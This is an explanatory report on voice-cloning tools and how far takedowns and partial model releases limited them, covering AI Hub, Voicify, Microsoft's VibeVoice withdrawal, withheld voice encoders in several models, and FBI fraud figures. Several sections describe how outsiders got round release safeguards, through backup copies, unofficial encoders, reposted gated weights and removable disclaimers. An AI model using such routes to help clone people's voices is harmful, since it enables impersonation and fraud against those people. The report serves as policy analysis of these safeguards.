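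Discord gave no official reason for closing the AI Hub server. In *Popular "AI Hub" Discord Taken Down Following Copyright Complaints*, TorrentFreak considered repeated copyright complaints the likely cause, since US law requires hosting services to act against repeat infringers. AI Hub's rules had banned copyrighted files, but some members ignored them. The operators of a replacement server said that somebody had edited posts to insert links to copyrighted material, which left Discord with no option. They had no connection with the original server, and TorrentFreak could not verify their account.

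The replacement had taken over AI Hub's short invitation link, so anyone who followed the old link arrived at the new community. Several other servers were ready to take AI Hub's place. It is unknown how many of the half million members moved, or how many voice models became harder to find when the old posts vanished. Some models had never depended on Discord. 34j's documentation directed users to Hugging Face and to Civitai, another site for sharing models. By May 2024, a website under the AI Hub name was offering a guide to RVC.

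When the server closed, users therefore lost a meeting place more than a technology. The loss could matter to beginners, because the server had put models, guides and people who could answer questions in one place, and a finished model is easier to use than a program that must first be trained on a voice. Experienced users could keep making imitations without the server.

### The threat against Voicify

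Voicify was even easier to use. A user pasted in a YouTube link and chose a voice, and the site separated the vocals from the instruments, converted them to that voice and mixed the song back together. Its founder, Aditya Bansal, a computer science student at Southampton University, told the *Financial Times* in May 2023 that the business was making "a lot" of money. By October, the site was receiving more than a million visits a month.

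That month, the RIAA reported Voicify to the Office of the US Trade Representative, which had asked for information on "notorious markets" for piracy. The RIAA listed only Voicify under a new heading, "AI Vocal Cloning", according to TorrentFreak's *RIAA Reports AI Vocal Cloning Site ‘Voicify’ to the U.S. Government*. It objected to the copying of songs from YouTube and to the altered versions that users received. It also argued that the site infringed artists' rights of publicity, which let them control commercial use of their identity. Unlike the complaint about AI Hub, this one covered the imitation of voices as well as the copying of recordings.

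The BPI, the British record companies' trade group, went further in late February 2024 and threatened to sue Voicify. Music Business Worldwide's *AI vocal cloning app Voicify offers 3,000 deepfake models* named Adele, Elvis Presley and Taylor Swift among the roughly 3,000 voices on the site. *AI companies and music rights holders*, by the lawyers Eziefula, Wilson-Bushell and Clover (2024), explains that the BPI's potential claim concerned recordings that users had uploaded and Voicify had used to train its models. Fans who wanted the imitations had supplied these recordings and could do so again elsewhere.

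After the letter, Voicify apparently changed some of its functions and renamed itself Jammable. It presented the new name as part of a move beyond AI voices, according to CMU (2024), and its lawyers asked the BPI for more time to reply.

Jammable also withdrew some of its best-known voices. On 18 March 2024, Hogg (2024) reported in *An AI platform set up by a college student has pulled down* that a message on the site said the models of Drake and Amy Winehouse were gone. Euronews (2024) still listed both singers among the available voices that day, possibly from older information. By the time Music Week published *How the BPI action against Jammable highlights the conflict*, the models of Rihanna and other big names also seemed to have disappeared. Music Week knew of no formal court proceedings. The site continued to offer other cloned voices. It isn't public how many models it withdrew or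 whether any of them returned.

Unlike deleting open software, the threat to Voicify could cut off its customers, because Voicify hosted its models. They paid between £1.99 and £89.99 a month. A customer who still wanted Drake's voice had to find another service or a shared model, or train a new one with RVC and ten minutes of recordings. Some people who had paid to avoid that work probably gave up, though there are no published figures on how many.

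Record companies and artists were also exploring licensed imitations. Hogg noted that in 2023 John Legend, Sia and Charlie Puth worked with YouTube to offer creators AI versions of their voices. This gave some users a lawful alternative, but only for singers who had agreed.

### What each action reached

| Action | Direct target | What people could still use | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
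| Author deletes so-vits-svc, by May 2023 | Code | Rebuilt version, copies on other sites, forks | The reason and the length of any gap |
| SvcDevelopTeam archives its version, 2023 | Further updates | The frozen code, forks, RVC | The reason |
| RIAA complains about AI Hub, May and June 2023 | Training files, the members who shared them, and the server | The server and its voice models, until October | What happened to the members named in the subpoena |
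| Discord closes AI Hub, October 2023 | A community | Replacement servers, models on other sites | Discord's reason and how many members moved |
| Voicify withdraws some models, by March 2024 | Voice models on a paid website | The site's other voices, open tools | How many models went and whether they returned |

These complaints went to Discord, a US government office and Voicify. None asked GitHub to delete so-vits-svc or RVC. Copyright in sound recordings gave the record companies a strong claim against people who shared whole songs, but a conversion program contains no songs. Voice models fell somewhere in between, because a model file is not a copy of a recording in any ordinary sense but was usually trained on recordings that belong to a record company. Nick Eziefula, a copyright lawyer, told Music Business Worldwide that a voice may not itself be a copyrighted work, though other laws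 may protect it.

This kind of enforcement mainly helps people with record contracts. Popular voices on Voicify also included Donald Trump's, and the labels own no copyright in his speeches. If somebody copies a private person's voice from a voicemail message, that person has no trade group to write to Discord for them.

Nobody measured harm before and after any of these removals. The available figures are counts of stars, downloads, members, visits and models, which show availability or interest. To tell whether closing AI Hub reduced harm, researchers would have needed a measure such as the number of deceptive songs its members posted in the months before and after the closure. Even then, a fall could have meant that the closure worked or only that the boom 34j described was ending.

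Record companies still pursue individual uploads. By October 2026, Sony Music had sent more than 260,000 takedown notices for deepfakes of its artists, according to 98.1 JJR's *Sony Music Seeks Removal of 260,000 AI Deepfakes*. That total depends on both how many fakes people make and how hard Sony looks for them. A month earlier, a nearly 12-minute imitation of Eminem went viral on YouTube (Tangermann, 2026, *Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song and It's Going Viral*).

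## What happened when Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice?

Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice, a free text-to-speech model that can clone voices, in September 2025, ten days after releasing it. Microsoft said it did so because people had misused the model, whereas so-vits-svc's developer never explained why that program disappeared from GitHub. Microsoft had been more cautious with its earlier models VALL-E and VALL-E 2, which it did not release.

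### What VibeVoice could do

Microsoft's researchers built VibeVoice to turn scripts into podcasts. The user supplies a script and a sample of each speaker's voice. According to *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025), the model can then produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four people. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeVoice*, describe how it works:

1. Two encoders compress the audio to 7.5 frames per second. One captures how the audio sounds and the other what the speaker is saying.
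2. A language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, reads the script, the voice samples and the speech produced so far.
3. A small network called a diffusion head starts from random noise and refines it, guided by the language model, into the next frame of sound.
4. A decoder turns the frames into a waveform.

VibeVoice can generate 90 minutes of speech because of its low frame rate. That much speech takes 40,500 frames, which fits within the roughly 64,000 tokens that its language model can handle at once. At VALL-E's 75 frames per second, it would take 405,000 frames.

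The researchers needed two encoders because one could not do both jobs at such a low rate. Combining the jobs in one encoder cut word errors from 6.22% to 3.55%, but it also lowered an automatic score for likeness to the voice sample from 0.68 to 0.45. With separate encoders, word errors fell to 1.84% and the likeness score was 0.64.

Microsoft released VibeVoice in two sizes, 1.5B and 7B (or Large), named for roughly how many billion parameters their language models have. In a test with 24 listeners, the larger model scored 3.71 for realism and the smaller one 3.59, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3.55 and an early version of ElevenLabs' v3 at 3.34. In a separate comparison, the larger model was also much better at copying a voice, scoring 0.75 for likeness against the smaller model's 0.59.

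CosyVoice 2, an older Alibaba model that had to produce the conversation in separate pieces, scored 0.73 on the shorter recordings in that comparison. VibeVoice's main advance was therefore in long, natural conversation, and it matched the speaker's voice only slightly better. That advance helps someone faking a podcast or an interview much more than a fraudster who needs one convincing minute on the telephone.

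### The safeguards it came with

Microsoft published VibeVoice under the permissive MIT licence. In the model card, the description that accompanies a download, Microsoft Research's *VibeVoice 1.5B* lists three measures against misuse:

- an audible disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI", in every audio file
- an inaudible watermark, so that other people could verify that a recording came from VibeVoice
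- hashed logs of users' requests, to detect patterns of abuse, with a promise of quarterly statistics.

None of these prevents cloning. The disclaimer and the watermark make a fake easier to recognise, as long as they stay in the file. The card doesn't explain how the program adds them. If ordinary code inserts the disclaimer after the model generates the audio, anyone who can edit the code can remove it.

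The logs could presumably cover only requests that reached Microsoft's servers, such as those from its online demo. Hashing also replaces each request with a code that hides the original text, so the logs would have been more useful for spotting repeated requests than for learning what people asked for. There are no known quarterly statistics.

Microsoft also listed uses that were out of scope in the card for the larger model: imitating a real person without explicit, recorded consent, passing off synthetic audio as genuine, and disguising a voice live on a call. Microsoft said these uses were neither intended nor licensed, but the MIT licence contains no such restrictions.

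### From release to withdrawal

Ecosyste.ms dates the GitHub repository to the early afternoon of 25 August 2025, Greenwich time. About four hours later, three users had forked it. Microsoft dated the release of the larger model's weights to 26 August, and two days later it added a notebook for running the smaller model on Google's cloud service.

On 4 September, Microsoft deleted the repository from GitHub and the larger model from Hugging Face. A user posted a backup of the code and copies of the models the same day, so the deletion left no gap in public access. According to the backup's page, *VibeVoice* (2025), the code was about two days old, so somebody had saved it before any sign of a withdrawal.

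The repository returned on 5 September with a statement from Microsoft but without its code. A day later, the people behind the backup announced that they would add software for fine-tuning, which can adapt the model to a particular voice, and they later did. The official version had lacked this function because Microsoft had put training code on its to-do list but had not released it.

### Microsoft's changing explanation

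Microsoft wrote in its statement that after the release it had "discovered instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It cited its commitment to responsible AI and said it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". A December 2025 copy of the project's front page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), still has this wording.

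By February 2026, Microsoft had changed the last part to say only that it had "removed the VibeVoice-TTS code from this repository". The entry is still dated 5 September 2025, so a reader who sees only the later version would not know that Microsoft had suggested the code might return. The project's separate website kept the first wording until at least May 2026.

Microsoft could not meet the original condition because people already had the weights. The revised statement drops the condition and describes what Microsoft did, but it doesn't say why the company gave up on restoring the code, if it had ever planned to.

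Microsoft gave a third explanation in its documentation for the model, preserved in *VibeVoice-TTS*. By April 2026, it had replaced the installation instructions with the words "Disabled due to widespread misuse". "Widespread" suggests more misuse than the "instances" of the first statement, but Microsoft published no figures with either. The company may have learned of more cases after September, or one employee may have chosen a stronger word than another.

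Microsoft did not disclose what the misuse was. Its list of out-of-scope uses included ransom demands, background music, and speech in languages other than English and Chinese, so the cases may not have involved cloned voices. Impersonation is a reasonable guess, since Microsoft cited responsible AI, which it would be unlikely to do over background music. The company also didn't disclose how it found the cases, how many people they harmed, or whether the users ran the model on their own computers or through the online demonstration.

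This makes VibeVoice weak evidence about the harm from open release, even though Microsoft is one of the few developers to have publicly blamed misuse. Other developers learned that something went wrong within ten days, but they did not learn which safeguard had failed.

### VibeVoice-Realtime

On 3 December 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller model that begins to speak about 300 milliseconds after it receives text. It handles one speaker at a time for about ten minutes. Its speed would make it more useful than the original to a fraudster on a live call, but users could not supply a voice for it to copy.

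Microsoft provided the voices as ready-made embeddings, which it said would "mitigate deepfake risks" and keep latency low. Anyone who wanted a different voice had to contact the team, and Microsoft did not publish the conditions for approving a request.

The model card, a copy of which survives as *VibeVoice*, states more explicitly that Microsoft had removed the acoustic tokenizer, the model's voice encoder, so that users could not create their own embeddings. Mistral and Kyutai have also released models without the voice encoder. The new card kept the disclaimer and the watermark but dropped the claim about logging requests.

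Microsoft soon added more preset voices. Wiro, a company that hosts the model, offers 25: seven in English and a male and a female voice in each of nine other languages. People who need a voice for a screen reader or a news summary can use one of these without cloning anyone's voice.

The withdrawal probably influenced this design, although Microsoft has not said so. The company had planned a small, fast version from the start, and its August page listed one as "on the way". It is not known whether that version would have let users clone voices. Embeddings also let the model start speaking sooner, so Microsoft might have chosen them for speed alone. The removal of the tokenizer is better evidence of a change in policy, because the only reason Microsoft gave for it was to stop users from adding voices.

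Microsoft still sells custom voices through its own servers. In October 2026, its *Turn enterprise knowledge into a personalized voice and avatar agent in minutes* promoted the hosted service Personal Voice to businesses that want an AI agent to speak in a voice of their choice.

### What people could still download in 2026

Microsoft never withdrew all of VibeVoice. In August 2026, almost a year later, its Hugging Face page, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, still offered the weights of the smaller model, which can clone voices. Microsoft had removed its code for running the model and its link for trying it online, but the weight files, a 5.41-gigabyte download, had not changed since the original upload.

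The larger model was available only from other people. That same month, an account unconnected with Microsoft offered a complete version, including voice cloning.

| Model | Released | Can users clone a voice? | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice-1.5B | 25 August 2025 | Yes | Microsoft offers the weights but not its original code |
| VibeVoice-Large (7B) | 26 August 2025 | Yes | Microsoft has withdrawn it; other accounts have copies |
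| VibeVoice-Realtime | 3 December 2025 | No, preset voices only | Microsoft offers it |

Microsoft has not explained why it treated the first two models differently. The larger model produced closer likenesses, so removing it first made some sense if impersonation was the problem. But the 0.59 score measures likeness to the sample, and doesn't show whether the voice would fool a relative over the telephone.

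The method also remained public. Peng and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and their slides still listed the GitHub page under "Code & Checkpoints".

Even technical readers were confused about which parts of VibeVoice had been removed and which were still available. In *Microsoft VibeVoice*, a Hacker News discussion started by the user tosh in April 2026, one reader asked what had changed since Microsoft pulled the project for safety reasons. Another replied that the original speech model was gone from the repository but that people could still find it elsewhere.

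### Did the withdrawal deter casual users?

Microsoft could not recall the model, but it ended official support. Anyone who followed an old link to GitHub after 4 September found no program to install. They had to look for a copy, trust a stranger's files and solve any problems without help from the developers. Some people must have given up at that point.

The larger model was also hard to run at home. In October 2025, *Getting VibeVoice Running on a Windows Machine with RTX 3060 Ti* (2025) described a hobbyist's attempt on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model, from a community copy, worked well. The larger one needed about 19 gigabytes and was extremely slow, so the hobbyist turned to a compressed version. A hobbyist could therefore still get VibeVoice working a month after the withdrawal, but this is weak evidence about beginners, since people who give up rarely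 write guides.

The download figures suggest that the withdrawal wasn't a strong deterrent, at least for the smaller model. In July 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* page on Hugging Face showed about 35,100 recent downloads of that model and about 649,000 of VibeVoice-Realtime, over 18 times as many. Many users may have been content with a model that has preset voices and doesn't clone. If so, the preset voices did more to draw people away from the original than its removal did. However, automated systems can download a model repeatedly, so neither figure is a count of people.

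Even if fewer people used VibeVoice after the withdrawal, voice cloning would not necessarily have fallen by the same amount. A casual user who found the GitHub page empty could turn to a commercial service, and from January 2026 could clone a voice with Qwen3-TTS in a web browser. The withdrawal was unlikely to deter professional fraudsters, who have money to gain from an hour of searching. It might have deterred a teenager who wanted to humiliate a classmate, and preventing that would still be worthwhile.

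Hugging Face could test part of this using daily download counts for the official models and all copies since August 2025. If total downloads fell after 4 September while those of similar models held steady, that would support the case for deterrence. Downloads of a single copy are not a reliable guide to the total. One page for the larger model showed only three downloads in a month, but it duplicated another user's copy.

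Microsoft may have better evidence. If VibeVoice's watermark survives in the unofficial versions, the company could look for it in reported deepfakes and compare monthly totals before and after the withdrawal. It could also publish an anonymous summary of the cases that led to its decision, including whether most offenders had used the online demonstration or downloaded the weights. Microsoft could have stopped those using the demonstration by closing only that, but anyone who had downloaded the weights still had them after 4 September.

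## Does releasing a model without its cloning part work?

Microsoft removed the voice encoder from VibeVoice-Realtime only after people had misused an earlier model that included one. Other developers have withheld part of a model as a precaution, hoping to offer natural-sounding speech without making it easy to clone someone's voice convincingly. Four cases show how well partial release works: Tortoise (2022), by the programmer James Betker; MegaTTS 3 (2025), by the Chinese company ByteDance; Kyutai TTS (2025); and Mistral's Voxtral TTS (2026). Outsiders bypassed two of the four restrictions, and Kyutai published other models with cloning within months of withholding it from Kyutai TTS.

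### Why users can't simply add the missing part

A preset voice is a file that the developer made by running the encoder on a recording. People can use the presets without the encoder, but they can't make new ones.

People who have a model without its encoder can't use one from another project. The parts of a model share a code that they learned in training, and a second training run would produce a different code. *Why can't TorToiSe be fine-tuned?*, by the programmer 152334h, gives the example of Tortoise, which represents sound as a series of whole numbers from 0 to 8,191. A newly trained replacement for the component that produces these numbers would almost certainly turn the same clip into a different series, which the rest of Tortoise could not use.

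The developer keeps the encoder, so it can still make voice files and check each new voice before releasing it to the public. That check is impossible once the encoder is public. ByteDance, Kyutai and Mistral all offered users some official way to get new voices.

### Tortoise: Betker withheld only the better kind of cloning

Betker released Tortoise in April 2022, and it could clone voices from the start. According to *TorToiSe Architectural Design Doc*, Tortoise needs two to four example clips. Betker's instructions recommended at least three clips of about ten seconds each and suggested YouTube interviews as a source. Betker did withhold a component that users need for fine-tuning.

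Fine-tuning produced much closer copies. In the discussion *unable to load the fine-tuned model*, Betker wrote that about an hour of audio was enough to reproduce almost anyone's voice nearly perfectly, and gave this as the reason for not releasing the missing details. In another comment, which 152334h quotes, Betker mentioned a fake podcast with Joe Rogan and Steve Jobs that someone made with Tortoise. Betker called withholding the component "my way of de-weaponizing it, to an extent".

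In *TorToiSe* (2022), the description that accompanies the download, Betker explained the decision to publish the rest. Tortoise read books and poetry well but handled other kinds of speech badly. Its training data contained no public figures, and Betker thought its imitations of them would not fool most people. Betker also supplied a detector that estimates whether a clip came from Tortoise. It correctly classified every clip in the project's own folders, but that is an easy test, and Betker warned that people could fool the detector.

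The last reason was that Betker, a self-described "tinkerer", had built Tortoise on a computer worth about $15,000. Any motivated company or state could do the same, so Betker preferred that everyone know what the technology could do. This is an argument for openness, but leaving out the cloning component could still stop people who can't build their own system. A state could train a similar one from scratch, as Betker had done over several months with about 50,000 hours of speech, but someone with an hour of a former partner's voice messages probably could not.

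At least one person, the maker of an AI version of Lex Fridman's podcast, had already fine-tuned Tortoise on several hundred hours of episodes, apparently while the component was still public. The maker wrote afterwards that a critical part had disappeared from the public release. For other users the restriction lasted at least until early 2023, when 152334h wrote that they still seemed unable to fine-tune the model. 152334h later reported having done it, but it is unclear exactly when, or how closely the results matched the real voices.

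### MegaTTS 3: an unofficial encoder within about four months

ByteDance published MegaTTS 3 on 22 March 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In its description of the model, ByteDance wrote that it had left out the encoder's weights "for security issues", which it did not specify. It probably meant the misuse of people's voices, because it promised to check users' submitted recordings for "safety issues".

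Users who wanted another voice could submit clips of up to 24 seconds to a queue. If a clip passed the check, ByteDance would make the voice file and post it in the same public folder as the others. The company intended this service for academic datasets and did not say whether it would ask for proof of the speaker's consent. Anyone who submitted their own voice would also have made it available to every other user of the model.

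An unofficial encoder was circulating by about July 2025, judging by sani2024's *MyTTS*, a copy of a demonstration that used it. Visitors to the demonstration page, *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, could upload a clip, type a sentence and hear it in the speaker's voice. The page's author found that the cloning worked "pretty well for some specific use-cases" but was "by no means the best" available. A usable encoder therefore took four months to appear, but no known listening test compares it with ByteDance's own, so it may not have been as good.

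Making the replacement took unusual skill, but using it took none, as with the open version of VALL-E X.

### Kyutai's change of course

Kyutai TTS, released on 3 July 2025, bases a voice on a ten-second sample. Kyutai withheld the voice embedding model, its name for the encoder, "to prevent abuse", and supplied ready-made voices instead. It had also considered a watermark, but explained in the model's description that users of an open model can easily switch one off, and that the watermarks in existing systems had not survived routine audio processing in its early experiments.

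Kyutai also invited people to donate their voices to this library. Between June 2025 and February 2026, it received 374 submissions, of which 228 passed verification. The donors gave up their rights under a CC0 dedication, which lets anyone use the recordings for any purpose. Donating therefore does not suit someone who wants a private copy of their own voice. The library also includes the voice of Charles de Gaulle, taken from a 1940 recording, although he could not have consented.

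Kyutai soon released a smaller English model that could clone. Kyutai's model listing, *Text-To-Speech*, shows the last update on 11 September 2025, ten weeks after Kyutai TTS launched. On an automatic test of voice likeness, the smaller model scored 74.9% and the main one 80.9%. Kyutai considered the lower score similar to those of existing models such as CSM, an open rival, and concluded that "it thus seems safe to open source it".

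This is an argument from marginal risk, but Kyutai could have made it about its main model in July. On Kyutai's own figures, the cloning it withheld then was no better in English than what the public already had. In a comparison it published with that model, CSM scored 82.5% for likeness in English and Kyutai TTS scored 77.1%. The two sets of scores seem to come from different tests, so the 77.1% and the 80.9% don't conflict.

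On 13 January 2026, Kyutai released Pocket TTS, which runs on a laptop and can clone a voice from any sample. Kyutai has not explained why it included cloning in this release. The September argument is the closest thing to a reason, and it would have been even stronger by January, when there were more open alternatives. Kyutai did not lift the restriction on the older model. On its *Text-to-speech* page, updated after April 2026, Kyutai still suggests that Kyutai TTS users who want more voices donate one, while it tells Pocket TTS users that they can clone any sample on their own machines.

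### Did the gate on Pocket TTS stop anyone?

Anyone could download a version of Pocket TTS that couldn't clone voices. To get the version with cloning, users had to log in to Hugging Face and accept the consent terms.

The gate deterred some people. In a Hacker News discussion of Kyutai's model that January, the user gropo could not say how well it cloned voices because that part was "walled". Another user, MatthiasPortzel, objected to having to create an account, connect it on the command line and share contact details. A third, rsolva, had tried cloning within three days of the release and found it worked much better than expected. These are only three people, but their comments suggest that the gate mainly stopped people who were only mildly curious.

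Download figures support the same conclusion. Early in 2026, Kyutai's listing showed about 32,600 recent downloads of the gated version and 35,800 of the open one. Automated systems made an unknown share of both, but the gate clearly still allowed a large number of downloads.

Users can now install the English cloning weights of Kyutai's model without logging in, because another software project has reposted them for its own users. Kyutai's Creative Commons licence allows this as long as the copier gives credit. The project repeats Kyutai's rule about consent, but Kyutai gets no record of who downloads the copy. A developer who wants a login requirement to last would at least need a licence that forbids redistribution, and even that would not stop people from reposting the weights anonymously.

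### Voxtral: a cloning result that outsiders can't check

Mistral announced Voxtral TTS on 23 March 2026 with strong results for voice cloning. In the paper *Voxtral TTS*, Mistral's researchers compared the model with ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5. They gave both systems recordings of two well-known speakers in each of nine languages and had them read texts in those voices. Native speakers, who didn't know which system had made each version, chose the one they preferred, judging likeness to the speaker, naturalness and expressiveness. They preferred Voxtral in 68.4% of cases, ranging from 49.4% in Dutch to 87.8% in Spanish.

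Nobody can reproduce the 68.4% result with the public version, because it lacks the encoder that turned the speakers' recordings into voices. Mistral's researchers announce the release of the weights in the same abstract as that result, but do not mention the missing encoder anywhere in the paper. Outsiders could at most repeat a comparison of preset voices. In Mistral's own preset-voice test, the preference for Voxtral was smaller, at 58.3%.

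The missing encoder is a small fraction of the model. Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) lists three components totaling about 4.1 billion parameters, including an audio codec with 300 million. The codec consists of an encoder and a matching decoder, so the encoder probably makes up less than 4% of the model.

Mistral has given no reason for leaving out the cloning part. It may have wanted to prevent impersonation, or to protect sales, since customers can record a voice on its platform and pay $0.016 per 1,000 characters of text to use it. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* notes that Mistral had released its earlier Voxtral models under a licence that allows commercial use, while the new model's licence forbids it. Mistral attributes the new licence to the preset voices, which come from datasets with the same condition, so the change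 may not be the business decision it looks like.

Mistral can delete any voice stored on its servers. It could also refuse a customer who uploads a politician's speech, though its announcement does not describe any check on consent.

### What users lose, and how developers have answered

Some users think that releasing a model without its encoder breaks a promise of openness. In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, the user twpc asked ByteDance to publish the encoder, arguing that its absence limited people's ability to use, study and contribute to the project. The user also thought outside programmers could find and fix vulnerabilities if they had the whole system.

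The argument about research is stronger than the one about public scrutiny. Researchers need to test cloning models on many voices, for instance to learn whether a detector can recognise the results, and a fixed set of presets is too narrow for that. Public scrutiny helps with software bugs because programmers can correct them, but an encoder that copies a stranger's voice is working correctly, so scrutiny would not stop it from being misused.

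ByteDance is not known to have replied to twpc, but besides processing academic recordings on request, it had already promised researchers voice files for some common benchmarks. These would let them measure how well MegaTTS 3 copies voices, but not study the encoder. Betker went further in one respect by offering to explain how to train a component like the missing one, though he warned that the new component would not work with the published Tortoise.

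Kyutai took the best approach. It trained its smaller model on public data and released it with cloning included, mainly for scientific comparisons. Researchers got a complete system to study, while Kyutai withheld the model it considered better at copying voices.

None of this helps a person who needs one particular voice. eWeek's *Meet Pocket TTS* gives the example of someone with ALS, which can take away the ability to speak, who wants to save their voice on a laptop in a file that only they control. Pocket TTS lets them do this, whereas with Kyutai TTS they would have had to donate the voice for everyone to use, and with Voxtral they would have to send it to a company and pay for each use. Kyutai knows these users well, since it released a demonstration of a conversation assistant for people with ALS in February 2026.

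### What the restrictions achieved

| Model | Released | Withheld | Stated reason | Official route to new voices | How long the restriction held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise | April 2022 | Component for fine-tuning | "De-weaponizing" the model | Cloning from short clips; no route to fine-tuning | At least until early 2023 |
| MegaTTS 3 | March 2025 | Voice encoder | "Security issues" | Submit a clip for ByteDance to check | About 4 months |
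| Kyutai TTS | July 2025 | Voice encoder | Preventing abuse, ensuring consent | Donate a voice to the public library | No known replacement, but Kyutai released other models with cloning after about 2 and 6 months |
| Voxtral TTS | March 2026 | Voice encoder | None | Mistral's paid platform | No known replacement |

The restrictions that outsiders overcame had lasted between about four months and perhaps a year. The two models with no known replacement for the missing cloning part may have technically stronger restrictions, or programmers may have had little reason to try to overcome them. Kyutai itself removed much of that reason by releasing Pocket TTS.

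Of the four, only Tortoise's restriction clearly kept from the public something that was hard to get elsewhere. In 2022, free tools could already imitate a voice from a short clip, but a nearly perfect copy was hard to get. The restriction's advantage did not last long. RVC appeared in March 2023, 11 months after Tortoise, and could train on ten minutes of audio, although its users had to supply a performance for it to convert. Coqui's *XTTS v2*, an open text-to-speech model, supports both short-sample cloning and fine-tuning.

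The later restrictions could prevent less misuse because fraudsters could use free, complete models instead of repairing incomplete ones. The open version of VALL-E X had been online for 19 months when ByteDance withheld its encoder. Kyutai listed CSM, another complete model, in its own comparison. Alibaba published the Qwen3-TTS models with cloning included two months before Mistral released Voxtral.

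Withholding a model's cloning part could work if it were much better than any cloning tool the public could download. Voxtral's might be that good, since listeners preferred Voxtral to a commercial rival, but no known listening test compares its clones with those of the downloadable Qwen3-TTS.

Partial release let developers share most of their work without adding to the supply of cloning tools. The public version of Mistral's Voxtral had 86,736 downloads in one month, and people who only need a book read aloud lose nothing from the missing encoder. People who need a particular voice also lose less than it first appears, because a patient who can't clone their voice with Voxtral can do it with Pocket TTS. Fraudsters can switch tools too, so the restriction does little to stop fraud.

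## How much harm from cloned voices is on record?

Whether a voice model is worth restricting depends partly on how much harm people do with cloned voices, and nobody has measured this well. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* puts victims' reported losses in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million. A few months later, one Italian bank sent €95 million to fraudsters after its chairman took a call in what was apparently a cloned voice. Neither figure is much of a guide to the total, because the first covers only losses that victims reported that year and the second comes from a single case.

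### How researchers sorted the incidents

In *Not My Voice!*, Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) built a taxonomy of harms from real cases. They searched three public databases of AI incidents and an internal one, and found 35 cases between 2019 and 2023 in which they could trace harm to synthetic speech.

The researchers first labelled each case with harms from existing lists, most of them written with text models or predictive software in mind. The labels fitted badly. One list, for example, treated impersonation as a kind of fraud, although people also impersonate others to mock them or to sway an election. The researchers then borrowed the idea of a "pathway to harm" from environmental risk assessment, meaning the chain of events that has to occur before somebody gets hurt. They revised the categories as they went through the cases several more times.

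The finished taxonomy describes the victim's exposure and the intent of whoever is responsible. A victim can be the person whose voice is cloned, the person who hears the fake, or someone else who suffers the consequences. The researchers added a fourth group, people the technology leaves out, but found no cases. In a typical family scam, the fraudster clones a grandchild's voice, and the grandparent who hears it loses money.

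The taxonomy also distinguishes between people who create a speech generator and people who use an existing one, and between deliberate harm and harm that is a side effect. Hutiri and colleagues found no case of someone creating a speech generator to do harm. The deliberate harm came from users of existing tools, which is why the release of those tools matters.

Most cases of misuse fall into five groups, based on victim and purpose: fraud against families, fraud against companies and banks, political deception, harassment and sexual abuse, and unauthorised use of performers' voices. A few cases fit none of these groups. In one, videos on a viral social media channel used synthetic voices to portray murdered children describing their own deaths. In another, anonymous callers used synthetic voices to make false reports that sent police to schools, hospitals and private homes. Those callers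 did not need to sound like anyone in particular, so they may not have used voice cloning.

The 35 cases show that these harms happen, but not how often. A database can include only incidents that became public, and some of those may have harmed nobody. Two of the six cases the researchers labelled as financial loss were demonstrations by journalists who cloned their own voices to test voice authentication systems.

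### The FBI's first count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime. In its 2025 figures, it separately counted complaints that mentioned AI for the first time. It received 22,364 of them, or 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total.

| Type of crime | AI-tagged complaints | Losses | Share of AI-tagged losses | How criminals could use a cloned voice |
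|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 71% | Fake endorsements by celebrities or executives |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 3.4% | Calls asking an employee to make a payment |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.1% | Calls from a supposed relative in trouble |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 1.4% | A false voice in an online job interview |
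| All AI-tagged complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 100% | |

Investment fraud accounts for most of the money lost, but much of it may have involved no audio. The FBI explains that investment fraudsters also use AI to write thousands of conversations, each different enough to seem personal. In business email compromise, someone poses as an executive or a supplier to obtain a payment, which can also happen by telephone or in a video meeting. AI-tagged cases accounted for only about 1% of the $3.05 billion its victims reported losing.

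The FBI's closest figure for voice cloning alone is its estimate of losses to distress scams, just over $5 million. That is about 0.6% of AI-tagged losses and 0.02% of all losses. The estimate may include some scams without a cloned voice, because the FBI doesn't specify whether it counted only complaints that mentioned AI. Fraudsters were pretending to be grandchildren long before they could copy a voice, often by crying over a bad phone line.

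People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the AI-tagged complaints and reported losing $352 million, or 39% of the losses in all such complaints. Most of this can't have come from distress scams, because the total lost to those scams is too small.

### Why these figures don't measure voice cloning

The AI tag means only that a complaint mentions AI, so it depends heavily on what the victim noticed. Someone who hears a perfect imitation of their son may never suspect a computer, so the most convincing clones are the least likely to appear in the figures. Conversely, a victim who has read about voice cloning may blame it for a call from a good mimic.

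In October 2026, a Florida sheriff reported that scammers had left a resident a voicemail in the cloned voice of a local officer, as part of a scheme involving fake arrest warrants. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*, noted similar scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania. Reports from those states described callers who sometimes sounded similar to local officers, but did not explicitly mention cloning. The callers could have cloned the officers' voices or just put on an accent. A complaint about such a call would get the AI tag only if somebody mentioned AI.

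The FBI sees signs of a large undercount of AI use in fraud. Total losses to investment fraud exceeded $8 billion, but only $632 million of that was tagged as involving AI, and the FBI concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Victims surely do miss some uses of AI, but the gap between the two figures can't establish how many, because it would look the same if most of these criminals had used no AI.

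Publicity can also raise the official figures even if the number of cloned voices stays the same. INTERPOL (2026) launched a campaign to warn the public that scammers use AI to mimic friends, colleagues and loved ones. If such campaigns work, more victims will mention AI when they complain.

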